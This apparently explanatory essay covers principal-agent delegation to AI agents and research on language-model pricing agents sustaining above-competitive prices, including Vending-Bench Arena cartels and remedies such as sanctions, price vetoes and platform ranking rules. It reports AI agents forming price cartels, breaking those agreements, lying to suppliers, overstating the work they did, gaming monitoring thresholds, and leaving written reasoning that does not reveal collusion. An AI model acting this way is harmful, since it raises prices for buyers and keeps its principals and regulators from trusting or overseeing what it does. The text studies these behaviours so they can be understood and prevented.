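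This works only if the shop knows how the two biases are related and the biases are in opposite directions. If both agents overspend by $200, they agree and the deduction has no effect. Two copies of one model would probably have the same bias.

### A supervisor with a bias of its own

A platform might instead have a weaker but better-understood agent supervise a stronger one. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the supervisor can tell how biased the stronger agent is, but not what the right action is. Suppose the supervisor is itself biased toward overspending by 0.1. The table shows how the human's loss depends on what the supervisor controls.

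| What the supervisor controls | Stronger agent has no bias | Stronger agent has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, with a fixed $500 if it refuses | 0 | 0.090 |
| The set of permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A supervisor that controls rewards replaces the stronger agent's bias with its own. Giving the supervisor this control is the human's best choice if the probability that the stronger agent has the bias of 0.3 is above about 12%. Below about 9%, simple approval is best, because it gives the supervisor the fewest ways to interfere with an agent that probably needs no correction.

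Bergemann and colleagues also design a menu of rewards that makes even a biased supervisor report honestly. If the supervisor misstates the stronger agent's bias, the resulting reward can tempt that agent into an extreme action that the supervisor would hate. In the shop, this could mean allowing a $1,600 order when the right amount is never above $1,000. That would be wise only if the supervisor were very reliable, since an honest mistake could trigger the same order.

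### Agents that hire agents

Marta's agent becomes a principal when it hires another agent to compare prices. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that such arrangements have the two standard problems of employment. One is hidden information, as when the price-comparison agent doesn't mention that it favours certain shops. The other is hidden action, as when it checks three shops but reports having checked thirty.

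Rauba and colleagues argue that software cannot simply inspect other software, because a supervising model can process only a limited amount of text at once and may be unable to interpret another model's internal calculations. If it did read everything, there would be little point in delegating. For a human supervisor, checking the work can also take longer than doing it.

They propose changing the agent's incentives, and illustrate this with a gold miner whose effort the employer can't see. The miner finds gold worth $2,000 two times in three when working hard and one time in three otherwise, and a failed search yields $500. A $100 bonus for finding gold gets the miner to work hard, which raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

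The analogy helps more in identifying the problem than in solving it. A miner wants the $100, but a price-comparison agent has no use for money unless its training or its owner's decisions attach some consequence to earning it. Rauba and colleagues expect language models to respond to incentives because developers train them to optimise objectives. Yet the GPT-5.1 buyers in the repair market understood the rules and still ignored the sellers' markups. Rauba and colleagues report no experiments of their own and present audits, reputation and tournament-style pay as questions for research.

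### Which assumptions hold in a market

These results mostly assume that an agent's preferences are the same during the test and the work. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so their results apply to an agent under given instructions. In a market, other people write much of what the agent reads. A shop that tests its agent on ordinary listings learns little about what the agent will do after reading one that contains a prompt injection.

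A designer also has to keep its promises. If the shop promises not to penalise a high score but later uses it to tighten the agent's cap, an agent that expects this has a reason to underperform. Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational delegation* (2007) studies principals who can commit only partly, including those whose commitment comes from a repeated relationship. It finds that when the bias is small, a cap is still best for any smooth distribution of the right action. Payment software can make a cap binding on the agent, but it doesn't stop the shop from changing the cap next month. Suppliers may also not want to take part in tests. Melumad and Shibano found that when the two sides disagree enough, communication helps the decision-maker and harms the informed party.

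The assumption of free and unlimited rewards is harder to defend. A developer can raise a reward in training at no cost, because it is only a number, but strong incentives for people are expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain that performance pay often makes employees bear unwanted risk. In Ambrus and Egorov (2009), *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, a principal can discourage certain choices by attaching paperwork to them, but then has to make the job attractive enough for the agent to accept.

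Paying the inspectors' scores in dollars quickly becomes expensive. With the multiplier of 225, the buyer would pay two honest agents an average of $150 each per bicycle to remove a temptation of $50. The buyer could recover this money by charging each agent $150 per inspection, but an honest agent that missed a crack would then lose a net $125. Each agent would face this loss in a quarter of inspections, and an agent with no assets could not pay it.

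Tian's model replaces the one-off decision with a continuing relationship in which rewards may cost the designer money and an agent's type can change. Future permissions then become a reward. Suppose an account earns an agent's supplier $2 a month, and the supplier values a dollar a month from now at 98 cents today. Keeping the account is worth 2 × 0.98/0.02 = $98 in future income. If misuse would bring in $30 now and lose the account with probability 1/2, the expected loss of $49 deters it. If the probability is only 1/4, the expected loss is $24.50, so misuse is profitable.

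This gives a reason to extend an agent's freedom in stages, though that freedom need not increase steadily. In one version of Tian's model, the restrictions caused by not knowing the agent's initial type fade at a constant rate. If half of a difference between types carries over from each period to the next, these restrictions shrink to a half, a quarter and then an eighth of their original size. Restrictions caused by being unable to see the agent's actions need not fade at all. Tian also shows that better monitoring can't hurt a designer who is free to ignore some of the results, but that disclosing everything may be a mistake. For example, if every small fault led to tighter permissions, agents would have more reason to conceal their faults.

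Money from third parties does the most damage to schemes based on rewards. The supplier, not the person who wants the bicycle, sets the rewards in training, and it may earn a commission from sellers. Marta would have to outbid the sellers without knowing what they pay. Sellers can also start paying after a test, so an agent that was unbiased in January may be biased by March. If they pay both agents in a coupled scheme, both become biased in the same direction and the scheme stops working. In peer scoring, each increase in the commission requires higher stakes.

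Caps hold up better because they limit what an agent can do regardless of who pays it. If a secret commission raises the bias of the shop's agent from $200 to $300, the shop loses 0.057 under the $800 cap, compared with 0.054 under the ideal cap of $700 and 0.090 with no cap. But a cap doesn't control how the agent spends within the limit. Once the bias exceeds about $385, the shop would do better to fix the amount at $500. A large enough commission would make the agent spend $800 every month, for a loss of 0.173, more than twice the loss from the fixed amount.

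## How pricing agents come to hold prices above the competitive level

A pricing agent can harm buyers even when it serves its principal perfectly, unlike an agent that a commission has turned against its principal. Suppose two shops in Marta's town sell similar bicycle helmets, and each has an agent that resets the price every morning. At the competitive price, where neither shop could gain by changing its own price for a single day, each earns $10 a day from helmets. If both agents charge more, each shop earns $15 a day. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level (supracompetitive prices) without any agreement. The shops don't have to communicate, and neither owner has to know it is happening.

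### The condition for tacit collusion

The high price is fragile because a shop that undercuts the other for one day earns $25 that day. What can hold it back is the other agent's reaction. Suppose each agent keeps the high price as long as the other does, and after any cut goes back to the competitive price for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar of profit one round from now. Keeping the price high forever is worth

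15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15/(1 − δ)

and cutting it today is worth

25 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that keeping the price high is at least as good if 15 ≥ 25 − 15δ, so δ must be at least 10/15, or 0.67. In general,

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

The numerator is the $10 the shop gains on the day it cuts its price, and the denominator is that $10 plus the $5 it loses on each later day. The threat to return to the competitive price is credible because, once both shops charge it, neither can do better by changing only its own price.

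Every seller has to meet this condition, so one impatient shop is enough to break the arrangement. If the other shop takes k days to notice a price cut, the cheating shop earns $25 on each of those days, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.67. So agents that reprice daily but see each other's prices only once a year are no better at colluding than agents that reprice once a year.

### What speed changes

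Now suppose n sellers offer an identical product and the cheapest one gets all the customers. At the high price they share the total profit equally, so each gets 1/n of it. A seller that goes one cent lower gets practically all of it for one round. Competition drives the price down to cost, so the competitive profit is zero. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.967 for thirty. The table shows what this means at 5% annual interest, compounded continuously.

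| Sellers reprice | Discount factor per round | Most sellers that can meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.951 | 20 |
| Monthly | 0.996 | 240 |
| Daily | 0.9999 | 7,300 |

Thirty firms that print a catalogue once a year can't sustain a high price, because a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for a year before anyone responds. If the same firms reprice daily, they can sustain it without being any more patient, because the firm that undercuts profits for only a day. Agents that reprice every second need hardly any patience to sustain a high price.

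The figure of 7,300 sellers also shows that this result describes what is possible and is not a forecast, since nobody expects thousands of sellers to find the same high price without talking and then keep to it. Charging the competitive price every day is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and so are many prices in between. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe the theory of repeated games as one of existence, not selection, meaning that it establishes which outcomes can last but not which of them a particular set of agents will reach. The condition also assumes that nobody mistakes a fall in demand for a rival's price cut, and that the game has no known end. If both shops knew that they would close on December 31, neither would have a reason to avoid undercutting the other that day, so neither would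 have one on December 30, and so on back to the first day.

### High prices without instructions to collude

Whether agents reach high prices therefore has to be tested by experiment. In the best-known experiment, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs set prices against each other. Q-learning is an older method that estimates by trial and error what each action will eventually earn. The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the other retaliated before both returned to the high level. Critics doubted that this would matter in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes a further dispute over whether such programs coordinate at all or just haven't experimented enough to discover that undercutting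 is profitable.

Language models can come to hold prices above the competitive level without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set a price in each of 300 rounds. It could see both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, but not the formula for demand. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention retaliation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was also a program.

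Prices quickly rose above the competitive level and stayed there. How far they rose depended on the wording of the agents' instructions. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other invited it to try risky strategies and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each version, the profit wording led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to joint profits close to the maximum. When asked whether undercutting sells more, agents with the profit wording consistently answered yes. So the wording seems to have changed how much weight the agents gave to undercutting, not whether they could recognize its effect on sales. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

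Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason agents kept prices high. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239, about a quarter of one percent, mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because this is weak evidence by itself, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it run again. Prices were substantially higher than without the change. This is much better evidence than an agent's own explanation, because it shows that the text affects the price. It doesn't show how much of the original price rise came from fear of price wars, since most plans never mentioned them.

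The pattern of prices also fits. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own and then gradually raise it again over several rounds. This punishment is milder than a grim trigger and more practical, because a single mistake doesn't end cooperation forever.

GPT-4 is an old model, but Fish and colleagues found the same behavior with GPT-5.2 set to a high level of reasoning. Better models fixed many of the errors that agents made in auctions. There is less reason to expect them to lower prices, because an agent that keeps the price high is doing what its principal asked.

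### Unequal sellers, and more of them

The sellers in most of these experiments were nearly identical, but real shops differ in patience, data and software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these differences one at a time, mostly with agents running the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and varied its data by changing how much of the competitor's price history it could see. Agents that cared only about the present charged roughly the competitive price, as expected. The table shows how far prices rose above that level in the other markets.

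| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
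| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The effects of patience and data are in the direction the theory predicts. An impatient seller has more reason to cut its price, and a seller that can't see price cuts can't punish them. But the effect was smaller than predicted. Under the grim trigger, the price should fall all the way to the competitive level when one seller fails the condition, yet nearly half of the increase remained, so a seller's impatience protects buyers less than the formula suggests.

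Pairing models of different sizes barely changed prices. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, which may have made the high price easier to hold. The Q-learning programs, by contrast, didn't respond to the language model's signals to set a high price.

The 36% for three sellers looks odd, since more sellers should make collusion harder. Part of the explanation may be that, in the standard version of this market, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. By Lee's figures, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. If Keppo and colleagues' market behaves similarly, three sellers could reach a larger percentage than two without colluding any better. The three sellers did take noticeably longer to settle on a price. With five sellers, no lasting collusion appeared before the experiment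 ended.

Five may not be a safe number of sellers with other models. Lee ran markets of four sellers using cheap models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. Each kind of market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Lee scored profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. When all four sellers used the same model, the Claude markets reached 79%, the Gemini markets 72% and the DeepSeek markets 24%.

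For comparison, a market would score 72% if all four sellers charged about 30% more than the competitive price, while Keppo and colleagues' four agents scored 11%. The theory suggests why four sellers may still be few enough to keep prices above the competitive level. In Lee's market, a seller earns 0.082 per round under competition and 0.201 at the monopoly price. It can earn at most about 0.355 by undercutting three rivals that charge the monopoly price. These profits give a threshold of 0.56, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of an identical product, because customers who prefer one product don't all leave when another gets cheaper.

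The GPT markets scored zero or less because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. A regulator that looked only at profits would find no sign of collusion in these markets, even though buyers would have been better off facing a cartel that charged the monopoly price.

Mixing the models didn't lower prices on average. According to Lee, an earlier experiment also found little difference between same-model pairs and pairs of models from different companies. The outcome depended on which models took part. Gemini opened with the highest price and led the others to raise theirs, while Claude opened lower and cut its price when its competitors did. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

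Raising the price was not very profitable. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. DeepSeek and Claude priced a few cents below Gemini and took its customers, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. Such markets might correct themselves if sellers could switch models, which Lee didn't allow. Shops that chose their software by profit would tend to move to DeepSeek, and markets where everyone used DeepSeek were the least collusive of the three that settled. But this depends on the quirks of four small models, and an update could reverse it.

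### How the agent is set up

The same model can also lead to high or low prices depending on its input and how it responds. Bichler and colleagues studied this in a market where sellers offer an identical product and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is barely above cost. They first tested seven ordinary learning algorithms, pairing each with every other and with itself. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 markets were near the competitive level. The main exception was UCB, which favours prices that might still prove highly profitable. Two copies of it kept prices close to the maximum allowed.

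How language models affected buyers depended on the set-up. Agents that read the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and chose a single price every round kept prices high even in this market. Other agents saw a summary of their own past profits and, once every 25 rounds, assigned a probability to each possible price. The software then drew prices using those probabilities. Two agents of this kind moved toward the competitive price. A failed attempt at a high price led them to give lower prices more weight, and the summary of their own profits did not prompt them to infer the competitor's intentions.

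The set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing an agent its rivals' prices. Keppo and colleagues' data result is cleaner evidence about that effect. Some sellers may choose the set-up that is better for buyers because running a model once every 25 rounds is much cheaper. A shop selling a product with a margin of a few cents may not be able to afford to run a model for every pricing decision.

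In mixed set-ups, prices never settled. One agent posted a high price, and another learned to price just below it and take the sales. Occasionally the first agent cut its price briefly to win back customers, then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". The agents kept undercutting each other, which looks like competition, but both still charged more than cost.

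Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about price data. In their model, sellers estimate demand from past sales, and some account for competitors' prices while others ignore them. Suppose two sellers with no costs each sell 2.5 − p + 0.4q units, where p is the seller's own price and q is the other's. The competitive price is then $1.56 and the monopoly price $2.08. If a seller ignores q and the two prices rise and fall together, a $1 increase seems to reduce its sales by only 0.6 units, because the other seller's $1 increase adds 0.4. The seller therefore calculates its best price as 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = $2.08. If both sellers make this mistake, they charge the monopoly price without any threat of retaliation.

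The mistake lasts only if the sellers experiment too little. Wu and Zeevi prove that when both sellers keep trying random prices independently, the market moves to the competitive price. They also find that a seller who takes competitors' prices into account earns more than one who doesn't, whatever the other does. Every seller therefore has an incentive to do so, and when all of them do, prices again become competitive. This is the best theoretical reason to think that algorithmic collusion won't be common. But the argument is weaker if the sellers share software. Wu and Zeevi mention work by Cao and Hu in which sellers using the same AI model reach supracompetitive prices because the model makes their prices move together.

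I see no real contradiction between the two sets of results, since the sellers use price data for different purposes.

Wu and Zeevi's sellers set the price that should earn the most in the next round. They in effect give later rounds no weight (a discount factor of zero), so they use competitors' prices only to estimate demand. A language model instructed to think about the long run can use the same data to detect a price cut and respond to it. Visible prices help buyers when sellers use them only to estimate demand, but may hurt buyers when sellers use them to respond to price cuts.

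Even when learning leads to competitive prices, it can take too long to help anyone. Bichler and colleagues found that algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and ten million rounds to reach them. 100,000 rounds take 274 years at one price change a day, or 28 hours at one a second. Language models adapted faster and profited from their slower competitors in the meantime, which gives sellers a reason to switch to language models.

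### When agents can talk to each other

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena can also email each other. The Arena was made by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes its solo test, in which each model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance.

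Agents that agree on a minimum price by email are forming an ordinary cartel, not colluding tacitly. The Arena therefore measures whether models will fix prices when they have the chance, and provides little evidence about whether prices would rise without an agreement.

For much of 2026, many models were willing to collude on prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier versions. When Claude Fable 5 then competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to start price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In separate business simulations that the company ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

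A round in July shows how such a cartel can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut both competitors, which is the deviation the theory describes. The Arena's fixed final day should also make agreements unravel, but Sol broke this one before then. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew their competitors were AIs but not which models.

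In the newest results, by contrast, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it every time, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

Press reports often confuse the solo and Arena scores. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest balance, $11,182. That figure was its solo average, and it came second to Sol in the Arena. The table lists the two scores separately.

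| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Arena round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | July |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | July |
| Kimi K3 | not listed here | about $3,200 | July |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September |

Arena balances from different months aren't comparable, because a model's earnings depend on its competitors. The September round also had only four games. Still, a lack of willing partners can't explain thirty refusals, and they suggest that a model's readiness to join a cartel can change a lot from one version to the next. The refusals don't show a general improvement in honesty, since all three of the September models lied to suppliers. They also don't rule out tacit collusion, because an agent that turns down every cartel email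 can still decide against cutting its price on the grounds that it would start a price war.

### Evidence from real markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues, examined the effects of stations adopting pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. If the software had just been better at judging demand, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern fits tacit collusion, which requires both sellers to take part.

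However, petrol is close to an ideal case for it because the product is nearly identical everywhere, local competitors are few, and they display their prices on large signs. The software also predates pricing agents built on language models.

Other studies find higher prices but don't establish why. Lee cites research by Musolff on Amazon sellers, whose repricing patterns look like tacit collusion. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay, who show that prices rise for everyone when some sellers can reprice faster than others. That can happen without a punishment scheme, because a slow seller gains little from a price cut that a fast seller will match within the hour. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Such firms may differ from others in many ways, so this is suggestive at most. The same study found that AI's share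 of all pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence there is. In papers dated eight days apart in October 2026, Wu and Zeevi called it sparse and Lee called it substantial, though both cited Musolff and the petrol study. Several studies now link pricing software to higher prices, as Lee says, but Wu and Zeevi's description seems fairer for the narrower claim that independent agents learn to sustain high prices by threatening each other. There is hardly any field evidence on language models. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

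Nobody can therefore say how often agents will hold prices up in practice. The risk is probably greatest in markets like petrol, with two or three sellers, public prices and similar software. It should be smaller where dozens of sellers use different tools, although Lee's results suggest that variety alone may not prevent it. Counting shops can also understate the risk. If Marta's town has ten bicycle shops and eight rent the same pricing agent, those eight may move their prices together, so that the town in effect has only three sellers.

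## Sanctions, platform rules and competition law against coordinated pricing

If two helmet shops' agents keep the price high without any agreement, an investigator will find only a series of prices and perhaps whatever the agents wrote while choosing them. The possible remedies therefore differ mainly in what someone has to observe before acting.

| Remedy | Who applies it | What they have to observe |
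|---|---|---|
| Sanctions during trading | A market operator or regulator | Every seller's prices or output, and what competition would look like |
| Prominence rules | A platform | Prices on the platform, sometimes including past prices |
| Laws against agreements | Courts and competition authorities | Contact between sellers, or confidential information that they share |

### Sanctions while the market runs

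*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions in a market with two firms and two products. Each firm's agent chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm.

At the competitive quantities, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product, its best output is 60 units, which raises the price to $70 and earns each firm $1,800. Dividing the market this way is a form of collusion, and language models did it in earlier experiments without any instruction to do so.

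The sanctions follow a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the evidence that moves it between states, and the consequences. A firm can be active, warned, fined, suspended or in a short rehabilitation period. One program checks the published quantities against fixed thresholds to detect firms that change output in step, firms whose output stays suspiciously similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that specialise in one product. A second program applies the sanctions. It can make only the moves listed in the file, and it logs each one permanently so that an auditor can check the sanctions against the published rules.

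Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm that completes two clean rounds can earn a credit to lower its fine. Before every round, both agents read a notice with each firm's status and advice on how to return to good standing.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. In one condition the agents had no rules, and in another they had only a written prohibition on coordinating, dividing the market or restricting output, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. A run counted as severe collusion if, for example, a firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product, compared with 64% under competition.

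| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Firms' combined profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings, while the written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the average collusion level from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

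The threat of sanctions alone was not enough. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction or other enforcement action. A real market operator would need the power to collect fines and a way to stop suspended sellers from returning under another name.

The results also probably overstate the benefit to buyers. The program that detected collusion used much the same measures of concentration and specialisation as the researchers did to score the results, and the notices told agents to diversify. If each firm made 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other, the price would still be $70 and each firm would earn about $1,580, but both measures would be exactly at their competitive levels. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. The drop in profits doesn't show how much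 buyers gained either, since some of it may be the fines themselves.

### Why instructions sometimes work

Other agents have obeyed a simple instruction not to collude. Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents in their pricing market, without explaining how to follow it. With the instruction, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. Each condition had only five runs, but the gap is far too large to be ordinary variation.

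Both experiments used GPT-5 mini, so the difference in their results more likely comes from the task. An agent that sets one price can obey the prohibition by lowering it, but an agent that sets two quantities has to work out which combinations count as collusion. In the two-quantity experiment, the written prohibition also included an instruction to maximise the agent's own firm's profit. Even a competitive firm would specialise to some extent, since one product is cheaper for it to make.

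But the task isn't the whole explanation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, 2026) also used a pricing market, with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, and found that prompts against collusion made little difference or raised prices to near the monopoly level. In a third pricing experiment, with DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning removed more than half of the price increase. None of these experiments varied the task, the model and the wording separately, so a regulator can't assume that an instruction that works in one market will work in another.

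Firms may not keep an instruction that lowers prices. GPT-5-mini's prices fell to about $1.04 on a product that cost $1.00 to supply, leaving a margin of 4 cents instead of the competitive 47, which would give a shop a strong reason to delete the instruction. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such instructions and that regulators may be unable to verify them. A rule about wording would also be hard to write, since the phrases that raised prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments seemed unrelated to collusion.

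### Checking each price before it takes effect

An overseer could instead intervene in individual pricing decisions. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested three forms of oversight in a market with two sellers: logging the agents' prices, asking an agent to revise a price once, and vetoing a price.

The best method depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded best to requests for revision, which pushed its prices past the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three methods.

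The agents' notes suggest that they interpreted the same rule differently. DeepSeek aimed to exceed the overseer's price cap, while GPT-5.4 mini treated the cap as a limit and priced just below it. Claude described the lower price as if it had discovered that price in the market. GPT-5.4 mini's response is the most worrying for a regulator, because a cap set too high could give sellers a common price they would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The overseer also has to know the competitive price to set the cap correctly.

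In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine models that agents' written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion, so reading it can't replace checking the agents' prices.

### Hidden penalties and an extra seller

Agents may not need to know the rule if it changes what they earn. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment mentioned above, Garra (2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*) compared a warning with two stronger remedies. The experiment used the same market as Fish and colleagues, including the wording that had led to the highest prices.

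One remedy deducted expected damages from each agent's profit, calculated as the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a chance of detection that rose with the market price. The agents saw only their reduced profits. The design draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine leaves a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The other remedy added a third seller that picked a random price each round, centred on the old competitive price of $1.47.

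| Remedy | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | $1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | $1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The last row uses a competitive price of $1.38 because a third seller changes the market. The extra seller had the largest effect, although it didn't specifically try to undercut anyone. Some of that effect is ordinary competition, and Garra notes that prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily a good target. A regulator would also have to find someone willing to sell real goods at random prices, which would be difficult.

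Hidden damages look more practical, but the regulator's formula used both the competitive and the monopoly price. Garra could calculate these from the experiment's known demand formula, while a regulator of real helmet shops would have to estimate them. The ranking of the remedies is also tentative because the experiment used one model and seven runs per condition.

### Giving prominence to the cheaper seller

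A platform can make price cuts more profitable by showing cheaper sellers to more buyers, so that a seller that undercuts the others gains more customers than it otherwise would. The platform can do this without accusing any seller of coordinating prices.

In the helmet example, the high price can last if the discount factor is at least 0.67. Suppose both shops sell through a platform, and prominence raises the one-day profit from undercutting from $25 to $40. Each shop still earns $15 a day at the high price and $10 under competition, so the threshold becomes

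(40 − 15) / (40 − 10) = 0.83

This could stop shops that change their prices once every few years, but it has no effect on agents that reprice daily, whose discount factor is about 0.9999. A patient enough seller will give up any one-day gain, however large, to avoid a lasting price war.

The reward for undercutting therefore has to last too. If the shop that cut its price keeps its prominent position and earns $16 a day during the price war, it earns more than it did at the high price. Retaliation then no longer deters it, and the high price cannot be sustained, however patient the shops are.

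*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies such rules in theory and in simulations. In theory, rules that need little information can help buyers a great deal, even when sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude. Simple rules did less well in the simulations, because pricing algorithms could take turns winning the demand and so share the profits. To break this pattern, a platform might have to look at past behaviour and treat sellers unequally, for instance by favouring one that had recently cut its price. These results predate pricing agents built on language models, which may respond differently.

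Platforms are well placed to apply such rules because they already see every price and control the ranking. That also gives them considerable power over prices. *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* (2025), a theoretical study of Amazon's Buy Box, describes a rule that gives prominence only to sellers who post exactly the price the platform has chosen. If identical sellers would all charge a given price in equilibrium under some rule in a broad class of prominence rules, the platform can choose that price and make it an equilibrium under this rule too. The platform could therefore use the rule to hold prices down or up.

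*The Limits of Search Algorithms* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a platform with two sellers. The platform specifies prices and gives second place in its ranking to any seller that doesn't comply. Consumers do best when the platform demands the lowest common price and shows the sellers in random order, but that policy gives the industry the least profit. A platform that takes a share of sellers' profits would therefore prefer a higher price.

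Shopping agents could make this conflict worse. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and sellers that exploit the biases of buyers' agents. The platform chooses which products to rank in the favoured positions, and the sellers manipulate the agents to make them more likely to buy those products. Together the two strategies did more than twice the harm they would have done if their effects had been independent. The platform and the sellers did not need an agreement to do this, so a law against agreements would not apply to them either.

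### Why the law looks for an agreement

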